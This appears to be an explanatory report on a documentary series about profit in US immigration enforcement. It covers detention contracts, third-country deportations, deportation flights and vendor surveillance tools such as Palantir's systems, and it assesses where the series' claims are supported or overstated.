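The series takes its framework from President Dwight Eisenhower, who warned in his 1961 farewell address about the influence of a "military-industrial complex" of armed forces and arms makers. It examines whether immigration enforcement is producing another such complex. McBrien and Bahuguna explained the idea in *Deportation, Inc*, a December 2025 podcast interview by The Intercept. McBrien called the creation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002 a pivotal moment, because the government began to treat immigration as a national security matter instead of a civil one, and money and contracts followed.

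The detention chapter has the clearest example of how profit could affect policy. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that detains and deports immigrants, guarantees companies such as GEO Group and CoreCivic payment for a minimum number of detainees, even if the beds are empty, and gets a discount on anyone above that number. ICE therefore wastes money when a building is half-empty and pays less per person when it is full. Congress has dropped a national quota for detention beds, but Bahuguna said these contracts preserve the same incentive.

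The chapter also covers tent camps and what McBrien calls "alternative jurisdictions", such as Guantánamo Bay and the CECOT prison in El Salvador. He wanted to widen the idea of a contract to include deals in which another country benefits from taking migrants.

To find the companies, SITU's researchers started with public budgets and contracts. They then looked for revealing details, such as the tiered pricing, and mapped contractors alongside detention sites and the areas where agencies operate. According to SITU's *Deportation, Inc*, the maps show patterns that are hard to see in procurement documents, including a concentration of profit in remote or poor regions. The companies range from Palantir and Google to suppliers of food and IT services. Some, such as Northrop Grumman, are weapons manufacturers, so McBrien thought that the military-industrial complex was sometimes literally expanding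 into immigration.

SITU also built a tool that estimates how many people a camp can hold. The researchers took tent types from the website of Deployed Resources, a contractor, and combined them with the standards the company said it followed. They used the tool to check political announcements, including a plan to hold 30,000 people at Guantánamo Bay. Bahuguna said the exercise showed that such plans were infeasible. McBrien concluded that when one company can't meet a target, the government will probably sign more contracts.

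The series page for Lawfare's *Deportation, Inc* describes a system in which "profitability increasingly dictates policy and enforcement priorities". This overstates the evidence. The contracts show that companies profit from detention and that ICE has a reason to fill beds it has already paid for, but they don't show that companies decide how many people the government arrests.

McBrien's own claims have been more careful than those on the series page. He told The Intercept that GEO Group's political committee was the first to give the maximum to Trump's 2024 campaign, but said he didn't want to overstate the profit motive, because political and ideological motives drive policy too. Setareh Ghandehari of Detention Watch Network, which campaigns against immigration detention, argued similarly on the Lawfare episode that the companies exploit opportunities that elected officials create. When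 another guest, Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, described the technology executives around Trump as lawless, McBrien replied that much of what the videos cover is "perfectly lawful".

Bahuguna also disputed the claim that detention centers bring jobs to nearby towns. A colleague had visited the area around GEO Group's North Lake facility in Michigan, where residents said jobs disappeared whenever the facility closed. More recently, it had hired workers from elsewhere because of language requirements. This evidence is thin, since it came mostly from conversations in local bars.

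### The Inkstick article

McBrien made the case in *The US Immigration Industrial Complex is a Threat to Everyone*, an early 2026 article for the foreign policy site Inkstick. He is the only author, though he writes "we" when he refers to the series.

The article opens with Tom Homan, Trump's border czar, who reportedly accepted $50,000 in cash in 2024 from undercover FBI agents posing as business executives. Homan denies wrongdoing. McBrien sees the story as a symptom of a larger problem. He accepts that governments often outsource work for innocuous reasons, but argues that contractors can erode the government's expertise, which then justifies hiring more contractors.

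He supports some parts of this better than others. On conditions in detention, he cites the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, which reported that 2025 was the deadliest year on record for ICE detention outside the pandemic and that the number of people held on a given day rose by 75%. But he gives no example of ICE losing expertise because it relied on contractors.

McBrien's Inkstick article is more hopeful than his December interview with The Intercept. In the interview, he said he no longer saw the kind of employee protests that sometimes led technology companies to cancel ICE contracts during Trump's first term, and he suggested that consumers might apply some pressure instead. A few weeks later, after boycotts and criticism from unions and politicians, Avelo Airlines said it would stop flying deportation charters. McBrien cited this in the article as evidence that public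 pressure can work.

### Public events and the chapter on removal

On 7 May 2026 McBrien moderated a discussion after a screening at e-flux, an arts venue in New York. Samuels, SITU's founding director, introduced the event, and the panelists were Bahuguna, Nealon, the immigration reporter Eileen Grench and Elora Mukherjee, who directs Columbia Law School's Immigrants' Rights Clinic.

The second event, on 24 September in Washington, previewed the next chapter, on removal. Orpett introduced it, and McBrien moderated a discussion with Ghandehari, the Intercept reporter Nick Turse and Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council.

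The Intercept published the chapter that month with an article by McBrien (2026), *Inside the Business of Trump's Third-Country Deportations*, about deporting people to countries where they have no connections. The United States used to do this as a last resort, for people who could prove they would face persecution at home but did not qualify for asylum. McBrien reports that the Trump administration has made agreements with at least 35 countries and sent more than 25,000 people to such places.

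After a federal appeals court struck down the policy, DHS scheduled a flight to three African countries for migrants involved in the lawsuit. Their lawyers won an emergency motion, but an ICE jet still flew to two countries with removal agreements. McBrien wrote that it was not yet clear who was on board or whether ICE had violated the court order.

The article is about business, but it also cites a motive other than profit. "The point is to scare people," an administration official said, according to a report by Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The quotation supports McBrien's earlier caution about the profit motive.

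On 19 November, a week after a nationwide grounding of flights, he and Nealon published another Intercept article. In *Everyone's Talking About Air Travel*, McBrien and Nealon (2026) argue that deportation policy is making flying less safe. ICE has traditionally chartered planes, but in December 2025 the administration began to buy its own. Human Rights First, an advocacy group, has counted almost 20,000 ICE flights since Trump's second inauguration, most of which move detainees around the country. The passengers wear handcuffs, waist chains and leg irons and can't unbuckle themselves. McBrien and Nealon say this violates a federal standard that a full plane must be evacuated in 90 seconds.

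The danger to detainees and crew is easy to see. The article's claim that these flights add to the strain on crowded airspace is weaker, because 20,000 flights over 22 months is only about 30 a day, while American controllers handle tens of thousands a day.

### Surveillance and automated enforcement

SITU had planned the episodes on deportation and surveillance for early 2026. The deportation chapter came out in September, and SITU scheduled the surveillance episodes for the autumn or winter. Bahuguna has said she expects surveillance to affect citizens most directly.

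McBrien had already covered much of this subject in *The Dangers of Privatized, Automated Immigration Enforcement* (McBrien, Sharma and Patja, 2026), a Lawfare Daily episode from 30 April. His guest was Chinmayi Sharma, a Fordham Law School associate professor and Lawfare contributing editor who had written a law review article on the companies that supply immigration technology.

Sharma started with Palantir, a data analytics company. In 2014, DHS bought Palantir's Investigative Case Management system for about $42 million to combine immigration records in one database. A newer layer, Immigration OS, adds data from other federal agencies, states and private companies, as long as the data follows Palantir's formats. Sharma compared the arrangement to a wheel, with Palantir as the hub and the other data sources as spokes.

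She then described Elite, a Palantir system that combines information such as tips to ICE hotlines and identifies areas where many people of interest to ICE are likely to be. For each person, it can produce a file with a photograph, address, phone number, workplace, household members and social media posts. Another tool, the Mobile Fortify app, is meant to show agents a person's immigration status. Sharma said agents had reportedly trusted the app over people's birth certificates.

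Cameras that read license plates are another source. Some cities refuse to share this data with ICE, but Sharma said individual employees have passed it on anyway. States may also sell data to brokers, who can then sell it to ICE.

Sharma attributes this change to closer ties between the government and technology companies, and to systems that can exchange data, rather than to generative AI. The federal government once needed states for information and staff, which gave states some bargaining power, but it can now buy much of both from vendors.

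McBrien was most interested in Sharma's argument that these companies oversell their products and that the products' errors may do more harm than their capabilities. Guyer had made a similar point about military AI in a 2022 interview with McBrien. Sharma answered that software that worked perfectly would be frightening, but badly built software is worse because agents treat its output as authoritative. She acknowledged that little is known about how often the systems are wrong.

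He also put to her the opposing case that governments often outsource work to the public's benefit, and that Americans had elected a president who campaigned on deportation numbers the government could not reach alone. Sharma replied that vendors' contracts bypass Congress and public comment, and that software can't refuse an order, alert the press or resign in protest. She gave the example of a tool that advises ICE whether to detain someone. Around 2017, officials changed it so that it never recommended release, and the public learned of this only years later.

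McBrien then asked whether the technology would spread beyond immigration. Sharma thought it was already starting to, partly because states buy ready-made products with federal policy choices built into them. She suggested that states ban facial recognition by police, let immigrants sue over violations of their rights, and stop giving data to companies that work with ICE. McBrien closed by calling the problem deeply entrenched but "not entirely insurmountable".

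Lawfare also tracks domestic deployments of the US military, as part of its coverage of the Trump administration's legal battles. The project doesn't appear in McBrien's biographies, and any role he has in it may be limited to the editing and scheduling that come with his job.
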